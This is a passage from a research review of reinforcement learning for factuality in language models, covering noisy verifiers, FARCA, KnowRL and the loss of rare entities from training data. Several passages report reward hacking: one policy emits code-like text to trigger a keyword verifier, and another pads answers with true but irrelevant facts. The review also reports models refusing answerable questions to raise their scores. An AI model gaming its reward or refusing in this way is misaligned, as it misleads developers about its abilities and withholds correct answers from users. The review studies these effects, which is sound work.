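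In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so learning stalled well below the accuracy of clean training. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less damage, because the policy could add it to an otherwise sound calculation.

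The initial error rate did not predict these results. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the error rate was strictly higher.

Something similar can happen with Singh. Suppose the policy answers "visual effects" once, "actor" twice and "stunt performer" once. Only "visual effects" is correct, but the verifier always accepts "actor" too. It accepts every correct answer and two thirds of the wrong ones, so *J* starts at +0.33. Training correctly makes "stunt performer" less likely. Once that answer has disappeared, the verifier accepts every wrong answer the policy still gives, and *J* is zero. The policy may then keep answering "actor" most of the time, because both remaining answers get the same reward. If the verifier had also rejected "visual effects", *J* would have started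 at −0.67.

Running the verifier several times on each answer reduces only random errors. If a developer takes the majority of five verdicts and the errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls from 5% to about 0.1%, and about 90% of rewards are deserved even when the policy is right only 1% of the time. If the verifier accepts the same 5% of wrong answers every time, the share of deserved rewards stays at 15%. Different judges may also make the same mistakes. One study in the review by Gupta and Joshi estimated that the combined votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

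Systematic false negatives can be less harmful if the policy can find another way to give the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues found that when the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with clean training. This helps little with a rare fact. If the verifier rejects "visual effects" because its corpus has no record of Singh's work, it will also reject a reworded answer.

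*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) is the closest test of plausible errors that a verifier accepts every time. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the answer key. An earlier study had reported that such a key worked almost as well as a correct one. When Zhu and Kang rechecked that key with language models and by hand, they found at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

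After they removed those answers, the trained model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematics benchmarks than one trained on a correct key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a confirmation-bias loop, in which the model earns rewards by repeating mistakes it already tended to make. When half the key was wrong, the forward correction and four other modified training methods did about as well as ordinary GRPO, more than 3 points below training on clean data.

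The corrections fail here because they assume that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and derive the resulting bias. If the verifier's mistakes favour certain answers, the corrected update still pushes the policy towards those answers. For Singh, the correction would give every accepted answer one weight and every rejected answer another, so "actor" would still get the weight meant for a correct answer.

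Their own test of uneven errors was much milder. They varied the false-negative rate between 5% and 45% depending on the answer's format, but kept the false-positive rate at 20%. Both corrections raised average accuracy from about 18% to 31% or more. The test did not include a wrong answer that the verifier accepted every time.

Zhu and Kang's results may still overstate the danger to a whole training run. Their noisiest answer key was entirely wrong, whereas accuracy fell by only 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong. But average accuracy on mathematics problems is weak evidence about the particular questions with wrong keys. If 10% of a factual dataset concerns rare entities and most of the errors are there, the policy could learn the wrong answer for many of those entities while the overall score barely changes.

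### How an average hides the problem

The same averaging affects *J* itself. Suppose a developer tests a verifier on 10,000 answers from the policy, 9,000 of them about popular entities and 1,000 about rare ones. These numbers are invented:

| Entities | Correct answers | Of these, accepted | Wrong answers | Of these, accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 6,300 | 5,985 | 2,700 | 135 | +0.90 |
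| Rare | 10 | 3 | 990 | 396 | −0.10 |
| All | 6,310 | 5,988 | 3,690 | 531 | +0.81 |

The pooled *J* looks excellent, but for rare entities the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. It rejects 70% of the correct answers about them, which hardly changes the pooled *J* because there are only ten such answers. A correct verdict on Michael Jordan's birthplace cannot offset a wrong one on Singh's profession, because GRPO never compares the two.

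Badshah and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B judging its own PopQA answers allow a rough estimate of *J* for a real judge, if we assume as before that 21% of those answers were correct. When the model judged from memory, 44% of its verdicts were right, which puts *J* between −0.44 and +0.29. *J* was positive only if the judge accepted more than about 60% of the correct answers. When the model could search, 88% of its verdicts were right, which puts *J* between +0.43 and +0.85.

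Search therefore makes the average direction clearly right on PopQA, but 88% accuracy may still be too low for training. In one mathematics study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges at least 92% accurate improved it. PopQA's average could also hide the same split as in the invented table.

A developer could look for this split by estimating *J* separately for each level of rarity, using the policy's own answers at several points in training. But if the policy is right 1% of the time, 1,000 answers contain only about ten correct ones, too few to measure a true-positive rate precisely. The developer could add correct answers from a trusted key, written in the policy's usual style. Even then, *J* can be positive for all rare entities together while the verifier always rewards the same mistake on some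 individual questions.

### Weighting a verdict by its evidence

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each verdict is and give doubtful ones less weight. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability by removing the most relevant evidence and checking the claim again. If the verdict barely changes, the verifier may have relied on general plausibility or irrelevant text.

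The method extracts atomic claims from the policy's reasoning and records which words each came from. A verifier rates how well the supplied text supports a claim, and the researchers convert this rating to a score *r* between −1 and +1. They then delete the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and compute a new score, *r*′. The size of the change determines the weight:

Δ = |*r* − *r*′|

*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2))

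The value 0.16 is the median change in a calibration sample, so a typical claim gets a weight of 0.5. A verdict that does not change at all gets about 0.31, and one that changes by 1 gets about 0.99. The weighted score contributes to the reward for the whole answer, alongside rewards for the final answer and the format. It also adjusts the advantage *A* for the words that state the claim:

adjusted advantage = (1 − *w*) · *A* + *w* · *r* · |*A*|

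Suppose an answer with an advantage of +1 includes a claim that scores −0.8. If *w* is 0.9, the adjusted advantage for that claim is −0.62, so training makes its words less likely even though the rest of the answer is rewarded. If *w* is 0.31, the adjusted advantage is +0.44, because the overall reward outweighs the claim's doubtful score.

Xie and colleagues first checked whether the size of the change predicts a verifier's accuracy. They took claims from a model's reasoning on 100 questions and compared three verifiers' verdicts with human labels. For all three, accuracy rose steadily from the quarter of claims with the smallest changes to the quarter with the largest. This is encouraging, but the pilot was small, and they did not report results by entity popularity.

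They then trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,500 mathematics problems. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B in percentages. FaithRL is the strongest earlier factuality method in the comparison:

| Training | SimpleQA | Average of four factual tests | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without factual rewards | 2.5 | 23.2 | 53.2 |
| FaithRL | 2.6 | 23.6 | 53.8 |
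| FARCA without the reliability weight | 3.0 | 24.4 | 61.4 |
| FARCA | 3.6 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The reliability weight itself added about 0.9 points to the factual average. On SimpleQA, the test with the most obscure facts, it added half a point to a very low score. FARCA also beat ordinary GRPO by 10 points on mathematics, even though the mathematics problems received standard training without factual rewards. This side effect is surprisingly large, and something besides better factual rewards may explain part of FARCA's lead.

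The experiments did not test what happens when a search finds nothing, because every factual training question came with Wikipedia passages. If a search returns no text, there is nothing to delete. If it returns only loosely related text, deleting one sentence should change little, and the weight will be about 0.31. This limits the damage from an unreliable verdict, but a verifier that scores unmentioned claims as low as contradicted ones would still penalise a true but undocumented fact at nearly a third of full strength.

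The weight can also be high for a wrong verdict. If a sentence about one Dick Hanley seems to support a claim about the other, deleting it removes the support, so Δ is large, *w* is close to 1, and the wrong verdict gets almost its full effect. The test measures whether a verdict depends on a particular sentence, so a well-documented fact can fail it if another sentence still supports the claim after the first is deleted.

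A developer could set *w* to zero whenever the search finds nothing relevant. This would work much like the no-signal rule and have a similar loophole, because the claim's words would keep the whole answer's advantage. Training would then reinforce invented details in any answer that was otherwise well rewarded.

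## What models learn to do about rare entities

A model can improve its factual score by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer those it would get wrong. If it used to call Tj Singh an actor and now answers "visual effects", training has improved what it knows or can recall. If it now answers "I don't know", it has become more cautious, and its knowledge may be unchanged. Both changes lower the error rate, so a study has to report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately to distinguish them. In studies that do this for obscure subjects, most of the improvement comes from caution.

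### Training on the more factual answer

Early factuality training was offline, meaning developers collected and scored all the answers before training began. FactTune (Tian et al., 2023) and FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) both used automatic checks such as FActScore to find the more factual of two answers, then trained the model with DPO to prefer it.

The more factual answer is often the shorter one, because it leaves out false statements. DPO can then teach the model to write less, whether or not the omitted material is false. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that many earlier studies lost detail in this way. (This is a different team from the one behind Binary RAR.)

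The researchers tried the offline approach on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote ten answers to each training prompt, and VeriScore measured each answer's precision, the share of its claims that search results supported. Fine-tuning on the most precise answers raised average precision on six long-answer tests from 45% to 56%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The researchers then added DPO, using pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Precision rose to 68%, and because the lengths were matched, supported claims recovered to 25.7. But the quality of the answers fell, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred them to the original model's only 38% of the time.

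Offline training can also make a model give fewer correct short answers. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model Skywork-OR1-7B with a version of FactTune and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 229 to 130 and refusals rose from 64 to 169, while correct answers fell from 7 to 1.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Online training scores new answers that the policy writes as it learns, so the verifier has to be fast. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues extracted and checked claims in parallel, which cut this to less than five seconds, and built the counts into a reward with three parts:

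*R* = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ · log(1 + *F*) + μ · *W*

Here *F* is the number of supported claims in the answer and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

A policy can raise the precision term, *F*/(*T* + 1), by leaving out anything doubtful, so the logarithm rewards it for including more supported facts. The judge closes a loophole that the researchers saw in early experiments, in which an answer could be precise and detailed but contain almost nothing about its subject. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes is, it said that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

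The table shows averages over the six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Reward used in online training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
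| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result comes from the version with precision and relevance (λ = 0). Its hallucination rate (the share of unsupported claims) fell by 23.1 points, and the number of supported claims rose by 23%.

With a reward for precision alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 but answers became less relevant, so this comparison doesn't support the paper's warning that such a reward makes answers much shorter and less detailed. Adding the detail term without the judge reduced relevance further, because the policy filled its answers with true but irrelevant general statements. Answers may have stayed detailed because of the 1 in the precision term's denominator. An answer with one supported claim and no unsupported ones scores 0.5, while one with fifty scores 0.98, so the term favours longer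 answers if they are accurate.

Supported claims in biographies also rose, from 10.3 to 14.8 per answer in the main version. This may not be a gain in knowledge, because the reward is only a number and contains no new facts. The model may have recalled more by reasoning before it answered, or chosen facts that are easier to confirm. The counts also don't distinguish facts about the person from background like that in the Wildes answer. Binary RAR, by contrast, left the number of supported claims in biographies almost unchanged. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check any of the claims, because of the cost.

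### Why rare details should go first

The precision term rewards a policy for dropping rare facts before common ones. Suppose an answer has 29 claims and the verifier supports 20, so the term, *F*/(*T* + 1), is 20/30, or 0.67. Adding another claim raises the term's expected value only if the verifier's chance of supporting it exceeds the term's current value, here 67%. That chance depends on whether the claim is true and whether the search finds evidence for it.

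In the invented example from the discussion of silent evidence, the evidence did not address 10% of claims about a famous entity and 60% of claims about a rare one. A claim about the famous entity that is 80% likely to be true therefore has a 72% chance of being supported, so including it raises the expected reward. A claim about the rare entity has at most a 40% chance, even if the policy is certain of it, so including it lowers the expected reward. The policy is usually also less certain of rare facts, which reduces the chance further.

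The detail term changes this very little. With λ at 0.1, the largest weight in the table, it lowers the threshold in this example from 67% to about 58%. The term also counts every supported claim equally, so a rare fact adds no more reward than a common one.

This is a prediction from the formula. The published results do not test it, because Chen, Kulikov and colleagues average precision and supported claims over each benchmark without separating rare facts from common ones. A partial test would be easy, because their biography benchmark comes from FActScore, and Min and colleagues had already compared its subjects by how often they appear in pretraining text. Scoring each group's biographies before and after training would show whether those of the rarest people lose the most detail. Testing what happens to obscure facts about famous people would require frequency counts for individual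 claims.

### More refusals, the same number of correct answers

KnowRL rewards refusal directly. A correct final answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. Correct formatting adds a point and incorrect formatting subtracts one. The reward also includes the share, from 0 to 1, of atomic claims in the model's reasoning that retrieved text supports. Leaving aside formatting and claim support, a policy with probability *p* of being right earns an average of 3*p* − 1 points by answering, which is more than the 1 point for refusing only if *p* is above two thirds.

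Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model this way. On SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while its correct answers stayed at 5 out of 300. For Skywork-OR1-7B, correct answers went from 7 to 6 while the error rate fell by 16 percentage points. Both models improved on SimpleQA only by refusing to answer more often.

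After training, the DeepSeek model still answered about 59% of the questions, and fewer than 3% of those answers were right. Refusing would have earned a much higher reward on almost all of those questions.

The refusal reward produced most of the change. When the researchers subtracted 1 point for a refusal instead of adding 1, the trained model gave wrong answers to 78.7% of the questions, about the same as before training. Refusals rose early in that run, then fell as the model went back to guessing. Removing the check on the reasoning had much less effect on SimpleQA, where the error rate was 60.7% without it.

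For comparison, the researchers also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which had the opposite effect. The DeepSeek model's correct answers rose from 5 to 23 out of 300, but its wrong answers also rose, from 234 to 250, because it refused less often. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose this model over KnowRL's, even though it makes more errors.

Fan and colleagues used KnowRL as a baseline for CorVer and extended its training of Qwen3-4B from 100 to 200 steps. Refusals increased on all five question sets, and average accuracy fell from 20.8% to 19.1%. The untrained model had scored 28.6%. After 200 steps, the model refused 26,868 of 40,964 questions, or about two thirds.

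Fan and colleagues reply that KnowRL is meant to reward refusal when the model is uncertain, and that their accuracy measure gives refusals no credit. Some loss of correct answers is part of the design. A model that is 60% likely to be right on each of ten questions earns the most reward under KnowRL by refusing all ten, which removes, on average, six correct answers and four wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. But this reply does not show that such training adds knowledge. After 100 steps, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA had fallen from 17.7% to 11.4%, so the additional refusals probably replaced some correct answers about obscure subjects.

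### Better recall of familiar facts, caution on obscure ones

A study from December 2025 shows both effects in the same models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on a mixture of short questions, mathematics problems and long-answer prompts. For short questions, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. The table gives results in percentages before and after training. The last column is the remainder, presumably refusals for the most part:

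| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, TriviaQA | 36.5 → 45.9 | 61.5 → 27.9 | 2.0 → 26.2 |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 1.9 → 2.2 | 51.1 → 14.2 | 47.0 → 83.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 33.7 → 45.4 | 65.9 → 28.9 | 0.4 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7 → 1.8 | 70.6 → 13.0 | 26.7 → 85.2 |

Both models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones on TriviaQA, where the subjects are more familiar. On SimpleQA, correct answers barely changed, and almost all the improvement came from declining to answer. This fits the view that a reward can only strengthen answers the policy already sometimes gives. However, the benchmarks differ in more than rarity, because the training data included TriviaQA's training questions.

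On TriviaQA, MiMo's error rate fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy began to rise only after the error rate had levelled off. A short training run may therefore teach a model caution but end before its recall improves.

The reward for refusing was much smaller than KnowRL's. Answering had a higher expected reward than refusing if the policy was more than 10% likely to be right, compared with 67% for KnowRL, yet these models refused far more of SimpleQA's questions. The size of the reward evidently doesn't determine by itself how often a model refuses. Wang and colleagues also used different models and data, and they removed the KL penalty, which Ren and colleagues kept.

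Long answers became shorter. The reward was 1 only if the reference text supported every claim, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. If each claim has a 90% chance of support, an answer with five claims earns the 1 59% of the time, and one with twenty claims 12%. On LongFact, Qwen3-4B's answers went from 22.6 claims to 14.7, and the share of correct claims rose from 90% to 97%. By these figures, the average answer lost about six true claims and two false ones.

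Results were mixed on biographies, where the untrained models made many more errors. Qwen3-4B's correct claims per biography rose from about 4.8 to 6.1 when the reward covered both the final answer and a summary of the model's reasoning, but fell to 2.7 when it covered only the final answer. The trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the biography prompts. Because the researchers counted each refusal as a fully accurate answer, refusals account for much of the rise in fully accurate answers from 5% to 44%.

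Wang and colleagues tried to restore the lost detail by rewarding the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. This version wrote more but had the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests. They also tried a judge that compared how informative the new and original answers were. This did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge rated shorter answers higher.

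### How rare entities leave the training set

Some of these habits may depend on which questions developers use in training. Developers usually filter their training prompts, and several common filters remove questions about rare entities even though rarity isn't one of the filtering criteria.

One kind of filter removes prompts with too little evidence. For Binary RAR, Chen, Asai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to pick out real conversations between people and chatbots that contained checkable facts. They then dropped prompts with fewer than three web pages, because sparse evidence is often not enough to verify an answer reliably. The filter suits a reward based on contradictions, since nearly every answer would pass if there were almost no evidence to contradict it.

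The other kind depends on what a model already knows. For their long-answer prompts without a reference text, Wang and colleagues kept only TriviaQA questions that their starting model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. A question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly passes this filter 99% of the time. The pass rate falls to 57% for a question with a 10% chance and to 8% for one with a 1% chance.

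Fan and colleagues kept questions that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes answered correctly and some that it had already mastered, which reduced their pool from 9,680 questions to 6,621. The reason to filter is to avoid groups in which every answer is wrong. In CorVer, every answer in such a group gets the same correctness reward, so the corpus counts largely determine which wrong answer training reinforces.

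Their results support the filter, even for obscure subjects. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on the full pool instead of the filtered one, its accuracy fell from 26.3% to 23.1% on PopQA and from 3.9% to 2.6% on SimpleQA. Part of the drop may be because the run was limited to 300 questions, and about 95 of them would have been questions the filter removes.

Filtering questions by past success causes a problem when a developer wants the policy to abstain, because it removes the questions the policy can't answer. Those questions most often produce groups in which every attempt is wrong, and, as in the earlier GRPO example, such groups reinforce abstention most. The policy then trains mainly on questions where attempting an answer is often worthwhile. This matters little for CorVer, whose reward treats a refusal as a wrong answer anyway, but a method meant to teach a model the limits of its knowledge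 loses some of its most useful examples.

A developer could filter for partly known questions to improve recall and add unknown ones to teach abstention. Wang and colleagues did something similar by making a quarter of their mathematics problems unanswerable. For a rare entity, the developer needs a trusted answer key to know that the policy's attempts are wrong, but can score an abstention without any evidence.

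### Whether caution carries over

If rare entities are mostly missing from training, the policy has to apply caution it learned from other questions, and some results suggest that it can. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and unanswerable mathematics made far fewer errors on SimpleQA's more obscure questions. Binary RAR's policy abstained on over half of PopQA, although its training prompts all came with several documents. KnowRL relied mainly on English sources, yet it reduced the DeepSeek model's errors on a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA from 68% to 58%.

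In other, less encouraging results, the caution that models learned from FactTune evidently did not extend from English to Chinese questions. Skywork's errors on English SimpleQA fell by 33 points, but its errors on the Chinese questions rose by one point. With the DeepSeek model, English errors fell by 18 points and Chinese errors rose by almost 8.

A model's caution can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the instruction, it identified none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. This would help with Singh only if the model can also detect that it hasn't learned his profession.

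The results may be mixed because, as Kang and colleagues found, a model responds to unfamiliar questions the way it was trained to respond to other unfamiliar questions. If a filter has removed most of the unfamiliar questions from training, the model has few examples to learn abstaining from, and may answer in the confident style it learned from familiar questions.

The main results for KnowRL, Binary RAR and the two long-answer studies are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show how a model's caution varies with an entity's popularity. A model that abstains on half of PopQA might be withholding guesses about the least-known people, or it might be abstaining on moderately known ones and still inventing professions for the rest. Fan and colleagues divide their PopQA results by popularity, and CorVer's gains were largest for the best-known subjects. But those results measure accuracy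 under a reward that penalises refusals as heavily as errors, so they show where recall improved but not where a model learned to abstain.
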